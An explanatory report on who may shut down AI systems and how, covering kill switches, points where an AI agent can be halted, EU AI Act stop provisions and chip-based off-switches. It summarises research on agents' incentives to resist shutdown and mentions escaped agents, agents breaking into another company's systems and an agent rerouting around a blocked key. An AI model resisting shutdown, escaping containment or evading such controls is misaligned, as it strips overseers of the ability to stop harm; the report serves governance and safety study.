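# Human authority to shut down AI systems: what governance frameworks require and how enforceability is tested

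## What does authority to shut down an AI system consist of?

Shutdown authority is the recognised right of a person or body to order that an AI system stop. Railways, chemical plants and airlines have long had rules about who may halt a running machine. This became a question for AI policy once AI systems began to take actions as well as answer questions. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) contrasts a chatbot that misinforms its user by making up a fact with a system that has access to files and can act on the same mistake by deleting the wrong file. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a "stop" button on some systems, and members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

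"Kill switch" is the popular name for the means of shutting down a system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, describes it as a way for an organisation to quickly shut down whatever processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. Refineries and chemical plants already use such systems widely. A kill switch may be one control or several used together. The term causes much confusion because it can refer to four things: the right to order a stop, the technical means of stopping, a duty to use those means, and the power of a public body to compel their use.

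### What there is to stop

A modern AI system is built around a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that once a developer publishes the weights, other people can also reuse and modify the model.

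An AI system includes more than its model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but counts a database that the model uses while answering as part of the system only. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and take actions through software tools with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives examples of these actions, including creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents.

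An AI agent combines a model with a conventional program that acts on the model's requests. When an agent sends an email, the model only writes the request, and the program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends the message. Perez concludes that ordinary measures such as revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop the program whatever the model writes. Someone can therefore halt an agent at several points, which different companies often control.

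### Four things under one name

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book operating theatres, move appointments and text patients. A software firm sells the agent and runs it on the firm's own servers, using a model that belongs to a large AI company. At two in the morning, the agent starts cancelling operations that should go ahead.

A hospital's duty manager has the authority to shut down an AI agent because written hospital policy gives it to her. She lacks shutdown capability, meaning the technical means to carry out her order, because the agent runs on an outside firm's servers and the firm's help desk is closed until eight. A hospital technician could cut the agent off from the booking system in a minute, but hospital rules forbid him to touch clinical software until the head of IT, who is asleep, gives a signature.

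The software firm has the right and the means to stop the agent, but its contract doesn't require it to act before morning, and its on-call engineer would rather wait and see. The hospital has a duty to its patients to suspend a system that endangers them, but that duty doesn't give the manager a working control. The health regulator can order the hospital to stop using the agent, but it doesn't learn of the problem until Thursday, from a patient. In a country where the regulator lacked this power, the hospital might have every control it needed and still be free to leave the agent running.

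In a more worrying case, someone was able to shut down an AI system without having the authority to do so. Perez recounts an experiment in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Stopping a system can also cause harm. If the scheduling agent halts halfway through moving forty appointments, patients may arrive to find no surgeon. A system's safe state is the condition it must reach so that stopping does no harm. For the hospital, reaching that state might mean restoring the last complete timetable and telling staff to book by hand.

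### Developer and deployer

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company that builds a model or system is the developer. The corresponding term in EU law is "provider", which has a slightly different meaning. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is a body that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The software firm would probably be the provider of the scheduling agent, even though it did not train a model.

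Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system (one whose use can seriously affect health, safety or rights) generally takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider no longer has those duties, even if it still runs the model. As Perez notes, the duty to act can then pass to the party less able to stop the system.

People disagree about whether the developer or the customer using the system should have the last word. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues for dividing authority between them. The developer knows the model best and sees dangerous capabilities first, so it has a strong claim to decide whether to release the model at all. But it knows little about a particular customer's contracts, local rules or chain of approval, and if it ruled on every action there, it would hold what Wang calls "authority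 without consequence". Wang argues that final authority over a concrete action should rest with the organisation that authorises the action and answers for it.

Some caution is warranted because Wang works at a private company and the paper ends by favouring one particular control design. The core of the argument still seems right for the hospital, which knows better than any AI company how a halt at two in the morning would affect its wards. The hospital may be the right body to decide, though it may lack the information to decide well. An airline does not build its aircraft, but it has engineers who can question the manufacturer. Perez observes that a deployer of AI cannot inspect the model and has to rely on the provider's account of it.

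### Perez's four questions

Perez breaks the power to stop into four questions. "Technical affordances" concern what can be stopped, where, how fast and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" concerns who may stop it, and over whose objection. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence sufficient to justify a stop, and "epistemic standing" concerns whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

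The last two, trigger and standing, are easy to confuse. A trigger is the event or evidence that permits or requires a shutdown. In the hospital, it might be three cancelled emergency operations within an hour. Standing is about whether the ward nurse who noticed the cancellations can start the process, or whether everyone must wait for the software firm's engineer to confirm them. Perez compares the answers across several technologies, three of which appear here.

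| Question | Escalator | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it possible to stop? | The whole machine, at once and in general safely | One train, with effects on the trains around it | Parts of the system; a halt at one site may leave the rest running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can act on it | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator each control a part |
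| What evidence suffices? | A hazard in plain view | Conditions in a rulebook | Largely the regulated firm's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | Passengers' and staff's | Developer, deployer and user each hold a fragment |

A dispute in June 2026 shows that a good answer to one question can leave the others largely unsettled. Citing national security, the US Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. The technical means to withdraw the models clearly existed. On Perez's reading, the parties disagreed about nearly everything else, including whether a way around the models' safeguards, which Anthropic called narrow and already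 known, justified stopping a service with hundreds of millions of users. The central disagreement was over who should have the final say on the models' safety.

Perez concludes more broadly from this that stopping is an institutional practice and the switch is only one part of it. The argument starts with a simple case, the escalator stop button. In February 2026 a man named Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, until a transit employee came. McCluskey died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Even for a simple stop button,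 someone has to decide how visible it should be, who may use it and what happens to people who misuse it.

The argument that a device is never enough is convincing, but Perez's claim that stopping is "not, at bottom, an engineering problem" goes further than the article's figures support. Perez used two language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and settled the contested cases. In 632 incidents, nothing stopped the system, although a stop would have been possible if someone had provided for it. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of these incidents and technical in 126, but it was technical in 30 of the 35 that involved agentic systems. This suggests that AI agents often lack a technical means of stopping them, though the agentic group is small. The large legal share overall depends heavily on a decision to count deepfakes and similar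 content as legal gaps.

### Law, standards and company policy

Texts about shutdown differ in legal force, and similar wording can make the difference hard to see. A binding provision creates a legal duty or power. The AI Act contains such provisions, and a company that defies certain orders under it faces a fine. Perez sorts binding stop provisions into three types: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build the capacity to halt into the system. A law may contain any one of these without the others.

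A technical standard sets out how to build, test or manage something. It is not binding by itself, but a law or contract can make it so. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a similar non-binding document, which Wang describes as a voluntary resource for organisations that design, deploy or use AI. The line between voluntary and binding documents is not always clear. China's Basic Safety Requirements for generative AI are formally a committee's technical document, not a national standard, but they are worded as rules that providers "must follow", and services must meet them when filing with the authorities.

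A voluntary company policy is a promise a developer makes about its own conduct. The best-known examples concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a policy a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" and describes it as a set of protocols, usually in if-then form, that commits the developer to certain safety measures once its systems reach a stated threshold. The company can change its policy unless a law or contract prevents it.

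### When a shutdown rule is enforceable

A rule can be binding and still be impossible to enforce in practice. A shutdown rule counts as enforceable here when it meets four conditions:

1. It binds a named party.
2. That party can fail it, because the criterion separates a pass from a failure.
3. Someone other than that party can check the result.
4. Failure has a consequence.

This is the report's own working definition. A lawyer might use a less demanding one and call a rule enforceable as soon as a court would hear a claim under it.

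Suppose the hospital's policy says that "staff shall retain meaningful control over the scheduling agent". That wording binds no particular person, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show a breach. Now suppose instead that the contract requires the software firm to bring the agent to its safe state within five minutes of an order from the duty manager. This sets a limit on halt time, the time from a shutdown order to the system's last action. The contract also lets the hospital hold two unannounced shutdown drills a year, planned exercises in which it uses the mechanism and measures the result. The firm loses a month's fee each time it misses the limit. That clause meets all four conditions and does not require legislation.

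Real texts often meet only some of the conditions. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with biometric data from its users' photographs. The order named the company and set a deadline, and a false statement about compliance could lead to a perjury charge. But the order lacked an independent verifier, an outside body that checks a developer's claims against a standard. The proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement, and as Perez points out, an outsider cannot readily confirm that a model is gone, because copying weights is quick.

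Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which recommends that each company have an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord does not mention halting a system. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

Companies sometimes stop a system without an enforceable rule requiring it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist and antisemitic posts, and Perez classes that as a private decision. A rule can also meet all four conditions and bind the wrong party. A five-minute limit on the hospital would be easy to test, and violations would be easy to punish, but it would do little for the patients if only the software firm could access the server.

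## What has to be switched off for an AI agent to stop?

Perez lists six places where an order to stop an AI agent can take effect: the model's output, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Stopping the agent at any one of these places leaves something running. No law in force covers the agent's server, the processors or the power supply.

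| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | The model writes no new instructions | The program can still carry out instructions it already has |
| Connections to tools | The deployer | The program loses access to a bank, mailbox or database | The program may try again or use another tool |
| The agent's server | The deployer or a cloud company | The program stops | The model still serves everyone else, and the program can start again elsewhere |
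| The model's servers | The model's developer | The model answers no requests | The program, with the instructions it already has |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Someone loses access to the chips | Chips already in use, because export controls govern who acquires a chip and not how it runs |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | The equipment goes off | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

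The list is not complete. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated through a shared store of software components, and Perez treats that channel as another place where someone could intervene.

### Two hundred invoices

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay 200 supplier invoices. A software firm built the agent, which runs on servers rented from a cloud company and calls a model that an AI company runs on its own servers. The agent sends the bank one payment order a minute, and the bank completes each payment six minutes later. After each order, the agent emails the supplier and marks the invoice as paid in the furniture maker's accounts.

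About an hour and a half in, the finance director notices that the agent is using an old list of bank details, so some of the money is going to the wrong accounts. She orders a halt. At that moment the bank has completed 90 payments and is still processing six. The agent sent its 96th order a second ago and has not yet marked that invoice as paid. The model has written four more orders that the program has not yet sent. The other 100 invoices are untouched.

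The AI company can stop the model's output by refusing requests from the software firm's account. This protects the 100 untouched invoices if the program has no second model to fall back on. But the program doesn't need the model to send the four orders it already holds, and they go out over the next four minutes. The furniture maker would also have difficulty arranging the cutoff, because it has no contract with the AI company and its finance director may not even know which company that is.

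Cutting the agent off from the bank works better here. The program needs a digital key to place an order, so once the bank cancels that key, the four orders fail. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim. This method can fail if the agent holds several keys. If this one can also charge a company card, its program may treat the failed bank order as an ordinary fault and pay by card. Somebody therefore needs a full list of the agent's keys before an emergency.

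The software firm or the cloud company can shut down the agent's server, which stops the program before it sends the four orders. But cloud systems often restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so someone must also turn that feature off. A sudden shutdown also leaves invoice 96 marked as unpaid in the accounts, even though the bank already has the order. If the agent later restarts from the accounts, it will pay that supplier twice.

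Shutting down the model's servers has the same effect on the invoices as blocking the software firm's account, and the four orders still go out. But it also takes the model away from every other customer relying on those servers. An AI company would normally prefer to block one account, but it can only do that if it knows which one. Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June because of a similar difficulty.

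Disconnecting a single processor would achieve little, because a large AI service spreads its work over many of them. Disconnecting all of them means shutting down the model's servers. The practical way to deny someone processors today is through the cloud company that rents them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and rates this one as deployable now. However, customers can move to a provider in a less regulated country, and this method does not reach machines they own.

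Cutting the power is the crudest option. At the data centre where the agent's program runs, it stops the program and everything else in the building once the batteries and generators run out. It may also damage the logs that staff need to work out which payments went wrong. Cutting the power at the model's data centre would not stop the four orders.

None of these halts affects the first 96 payments. The bank will complete the six it is processing unless it cancels them. The 90 completed payments stay in place until someone recovers the money, and 95 suppliers have an email saying they have been paid. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of stopping. They include changes to systems the deployer owns, such as the furniture maker's accounts.

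The finance director could also simply tell the agent to stop, which may well work, but there are theoretical reasons not to depend on it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. Suppose the robot sees a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, and the robot does better to act. The robot's incentive to accept shutdown therefore shrinks as it becomes more certain or the human makes more mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with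 private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play even when the human is perfectly rational. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that, under modest-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. Thornley also argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that this does not show that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong and an agent that respects human wishes may act on it. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about what agents believe and care about. He also argues that one training method meant to remove resistance makes agents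 less useful, because it leaves them indifferent to how long they run. This dispute is unresolved, but a control that the agent cannot alter works whichever side is right, and Perez concludes that a stop must rest on such controls.

### A safe state for the invoices

In a safe state, the furniture maker's staff would know whether each invoice is unpaid, correctly paid or paid to the wrong account. No order would be waiting anywhere, and the agent would be unable to place another.

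The finance director should call the bank first, because the oldest of the six payments will go through within a minute and the newest within six. On the same call, the bank can cancel the agent's key, which also stops the four unsent orders. The software firm can then copy the program's logs, turn off automatic restarts and shut the program down. After that, staff can compare the bank's statement with the accounts, and will find the discrepancy over invoice 96. They can ask the bank to recover the misdirected money, write to the suppliers who received a false email, and pay any urgent invoices by hand.

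If she called the cloud company first, she might stop the program sooner but lose the logs, and the six payments would go through in the meantime. Perez says more generally that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where the halt took place and what people preserved at each step. Chemical plant operators have long worked this way, shutting plants down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the accident they want to prevent.

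Planning can prevent some of the damage. Perez proposes that, for certain actions, the law should require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before completing it, or a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a time. If the bank had held each of the furniture maker's payments for two hours, it could still have cancelled all 96. A two-hour delay would hardly matter to a timber merchant but could matter a great deal to a hospital buying a drug it needs that afternoon. Perez would limit delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

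Perez also recommends keeping essential records where the agent cannot change them. In this example, the bank's statement is such a record. The furniture maker's own accounts are less reliable because the agent has been making entries in them that morning.

This plan requires the furniture maker, the bank and the software firm to act within minutes of one another, and a harder case would also involve the cloud company and the AI company. Perez found no law that obliges firms sharing a deployment to cooperate when someone needs to stop it. As a precedent, Perez cites the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily to contain it, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

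Each firm must also check that a stop order is genuine. If a cloud company shut down a customer's server for any caller who sounded like a finance director, strangers could sabotage its customers. Perez therefore wants firms to verify who is giving the order and whether that person is authorized to make this particular halt, using systems independent of the agent. These checks take time, and the invoice agent sends another payment every minute. So it would help if the firms agreed, when they sign their contracts, who may give the order and how that person proves their authority.

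### Narrow and broad interventions

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in November 2026, similarly divide the ways to halt an AI system into "intervention levels", which run from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let the system act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the company that developed the technology, so the bank in the invoice example would count as one.

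In the CSET account, an intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network, an operator can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, an operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader interventions can cause more collateral damage. Cancelling the invoice agent's bank key affects only the furniture maker, but shutting down the model's servers could also stop a hospital's scheduling agent that uses the same model.

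The right choice also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, responders may be able to block the criminal's internet address, restrict access to the model, block the program that connects the model to its tools, or disconnect chips. An AI agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge is much harder to deal with. A narrow intervention requires knowing where the agent is, and responders may not know this. Feldgoise and colleagues expect such an escape to need a combination of broader interventions and more coordination, and accept that a serious incident may justify more disruption.

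They suggest several questions for an official to answer before ordering a shutdown:

- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive intervention, or combination of them, that will halt it?
- Who owns that intervention, and how can the official contact them?
- How will anyone evaluate the intervention and verify it?

The questions are easy to answer in the invoice example. The orders come from one program, cancelling one key stops them, the bank can cancel it, and the bank's records will show whether any more orders get through. For an escaped agent, each question could take days to answer. Verifying that it has stopped would be especially hard, since an agent with no visible activity may still be running.

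Looking for the least disruptive option is sensible when there is time, but otherwise it may be better to start with a broad halt and then narrow it. A finance director who doesn't know how many keys her agent holds could reasonably ask the bank to freeze all outgoing payments for an hour. Some legitimate payments would be late, but that is easier to fix than money sent to the wrong accounts.

### Models that anyone can download

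If the software firm had instead downloaded a model with published weights and run it on rented servers, the firm would control both the model's output and its servers. This particular agent would be easier to stop because there would be one fewer company to call.

But the developer that trained the model could not stop it. Weights are ordinary computer files that can be run without any connection to the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend and no way to send a stop order. The developer and other sites can remove the files from their websites, but that only prevents new downloads from those sites, and existing copies still work. Perez notes that none of the laws and policies surveyed addresses the sites that distribute models.

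A developer that publishes a model's weights usually has no list of who holds copies, unlike a carmaker issuing a recall, which knows how many cars it sold and can trace many of the owners. Even a complete list of downloads would miss the copies that people passed on. Stolen weights present the same difficulty.

People can still stop particular uses of a published model. A bank can refuse an agent's payments, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model for a customer. But Ansari points out that the cloud company cannot stop customers who move elsewhere or people who run the model on their own machines. A developer that wants to keep the ability to withdraw a model everywhere can reliably do so only by acting before it publishes the weights.

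### Off-switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build the off-switch into the chips. A large model needs powerful specialised chips no matter who holds its weights, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, proposed that AI chips should need an "operating license" to run, according to Axios. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which each chip gets a fixed budget of calculations. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows severely unless an outside authority renews it.

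*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling an operation the chip cannot do without. Whenever the chip powers on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero. To get an allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants permission, probably through the chip's owner. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

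Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", like the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, but a chip that needs regular permission will stop when the permission runs out. This would extend control to copied or stolen weights, as long as they ran on chips with the new circuits.

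The same feature makes the switch slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down legitimate users. If the authority refused to renew a licence, the chip could therefore keep running for days, while the invoice agent would have finished its remaining 104 payments in under two hours. The switch would also stop everything on the chip, because the blocks check only whether the chip has permission to run, not what it is running. These compromises are reasonable for Petrie's main purpose, preventing the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but they make the design a poor tool for stopping a single faulty agent.

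Anyone who destroyed every copy of the authority's keys would permanently disable the chips, and anyone who stole a copy could issue unlimited licences. To guard against both, Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys.

It is uncertain how secure the chips could be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that both run AI work and check that it complies with an agreement. It argues that people will probably be able to get around such controls unless governments and companies make a major effort, which could mean replacing millions of chips. Companies have commercial reasons to resist, since better security can delay a new chip. Petrie's design partly addresses this concern by spreading the control over thousands of circuits, so that defeating one achieves little. It would still have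 to be built into new chips, and the old ones would remain in use.

Ansari rates off-switches of this kind as technically plausible but says they still need research and have no working prototype. For controls built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, or five and a half to eight years in total.

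The political obstacles may be harder to overcome. Whoever could disable chips remotely would have power over every country that depended on them, and Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable. CNAS (2024) cites the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which was meant to improve security but had a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip might make the idea easier to accept, but Ansari says nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Petrie leaves open who would hold this authority and mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as candidates.

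## What do laws and standards now in force require?

Perez searched forty documents that govern AI and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law of 2020 and Vietnam's AI law of 2025. The EU's clauses on this do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so only the Korean and Vietnamese ones currently apply.

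### How the survey counted

Perez surveyed documents whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, including national and regional laws, international agreements, technical standards and the policies of several AI developers. The survey omits laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that ban a type of output, such as deepfakes. Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute to include as of July 2026. Taiwan's law states principles, and Japan's grants no power to halt a system.

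Perez counted any binding provision in these documents for halting a system or service, whether it was a power, a duty or a design requirement. Perez excluded provisions for cutting off a single user while the system runs for everyone else.

These choices affect the survey's result a good deal. A Texas statute directs the state to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of a self-driving vehicle that is not safe to operate. This power to stop a system is clearer than some on Perez's list, but the survey excludes it because it is in a transport code. The survey does include Korea's AI Act of 2026, because an order to end a violation might force a company to withdraw its system, though a stricter reader would leave the Act out.

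The forty also include about a dozen voluntary documents, which cannot contain binding rules, and thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem. Counting the chatbot laws as one gives seven out of 28. That fraction matters less than how widely the seven differ in who may stop what.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in such a way that the people overseeing a system can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". That procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

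The wording gives providers a lot of discretion. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider must build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible". A provider may instead specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Instructions telling a customer which key to cancel and whom to phone could therefore be part of a lawful "similar procedure".

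The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a halt time. Article 14 clearly meets two of the four conditions for an enforceable rule, because it binds the provider and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is less clear whether a provider can fail it. An authority could easily find a breach if a high-risk system had no stopping procedure, but would find it harder if the system took six hours to halt, or halted with forty hospital appointments half moved. The authority's best argument would be that Article 14 also requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", but a provider could reasonably reply that nobody had specified how quickly it must halt.

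Two other provisions support the stop button. Before anyone uses the system, the provider must assess in its technical documentation what oversight the system needs, and describe the oversight measures in its instructions to the deployer. Perez also points out that no public authority has power over the button. If a hospital's overseer declines to press it, a regulator cannot use Article 14 to press it instead.

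Most AI systems will never need a stop button under the Act. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says it estimated when drafting the Act that 85% of AI systems would carry no obligations under it. The Commission also confirms that the Act's rules apply to AI agents. However, an agent needs a stop button only if its intended use is high-risk. The furniture maker's invoice agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not among the uses the Act lists. The hospital's scheduling agent is a borderline case.

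### The deployer's duty to suspend

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The hospital would have to give its night technician authority over the scheduling software or assign oversight to someone who already has it.

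The deployer must also monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority "without undue delay".

The weak point is the trigger for suspension, because the deployer decides for itself whether it has reason to think there is a risk, using monitoring instructions written by the provider. Perez calls this a "self-judging trigger". A hospital that had seen three emergency operations disappear from the schedule would plainly have reason to suspend, but a bank whose lending system was slightly unfair to one group might never notice, since it cannot inspect the model. A deployer that does notice a risk can suspend only its own use, so the system keeps running for every other customer.

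The provider has a matching duty under Article 20 to correct a system that breaks the rules, if necessary by disabling, withdrawing or recalling it. The provider must also tell its distributors, deployers and importers what it has done. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which these parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

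### Which EU rules apply today

Articles 14, 20 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers said this was mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise providers.

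The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, the three articles apply from 2 December 2027. For AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, they apply from 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so the requirement for a stop button on an AI-controlled industrial robot will come from machinery law.

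Even then, many systems will be exempt. The postponed rules cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. One unit on the market is enough for the exemption, so a provider that lawfully sells a single copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model for years without a stop button, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so it also removes the duty to suspend. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

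This gives providers an incentive to release systems early and put off redesigning them. It is also an odd result for a safety rule, because the oldest systems may well be the ones that most need a reliable way to be stopped.

The powers of public authorities were not postponed. Articles 79 to 83, on market surveillance, and Article 93, on general-purpose models, have applied since 2 August 2026.

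### Taking a system off the EU market

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that suspects an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). If it does not, the authority requires the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, up to 15 working days. If the company misses the deadline, the authority must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system on its own territory. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright bans.

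In consumer goods law, to "withdraw" a product is to remove it from sale, and to "recall" it is to get it back from buyers. For AI, the Act's definition of recall also includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. According to Perez, only this definition extends the authorities' powers to systems in operation. An authority can therefore require a company to disable a running system, but only after an evaluation and a finding of non-compliance.

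An AI system can breach few of the AI Act's rules at present, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The rules that do apply are mainly the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, both of which expanded on 2 December 2026. Article 5 now bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to conditions, and Article 50 now requires providers of older image, audio, video and text generators to mark their output as artificial. A national authority could therefore act today against an app that undresses people in photographs. But a hospital agent that cancels operations breaks neither rule, so an authority that wanted to stop it would probably have to use a law other than the AI Act.

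Article 82 will eventually fill part of this gap. It requires the authority to make a company remove the risk when a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation or the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. If the fault persists, the authority can ban or recall the system. Both articles concern high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before December 2027.

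The Digital Omnibus also moved some of this work from national authorities to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems, such as chatbots and agents, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The national authority would still supervise the hospital's scheduling agent, because different companies made the agent and the model.

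For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, including withdrawal and recall. It can enter business premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies. These powers are among the strongest in the Act, but Perez's table of the Act's stopping provisions does not list them. They are slow to use because the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it adopts a decision on non-compliance. When a national authority asks it to look into a system, the Office also has up to four months to say whether it will.

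### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers another way to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

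A provider that refuses the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is in practice an order.

The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) is partly right to describe Article 93 as a shutdown power that Europe already has and the United States lacks. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, withdrawing it from the EU market means refusing requests from European customers, which shuts it down for them. But the developer can keep running it for customers elsewhere and for its own staff. If the developer has published the weights, a recall does not affect copies people already have.

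The Act may also not cover models that a company has never sold. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI said that the model driving them was internal and had never been on the market. The Next Web notes that this makes it unclear whether the Act's duty to report serious incidents covered the episode. It seems even more doubtful that Article 93 would apply, since a model that was never on the market is hard to withdraw from it. In September, the outlet could not establish whether the Commission had used its new powers, because the AI Office publishes nothing about them.

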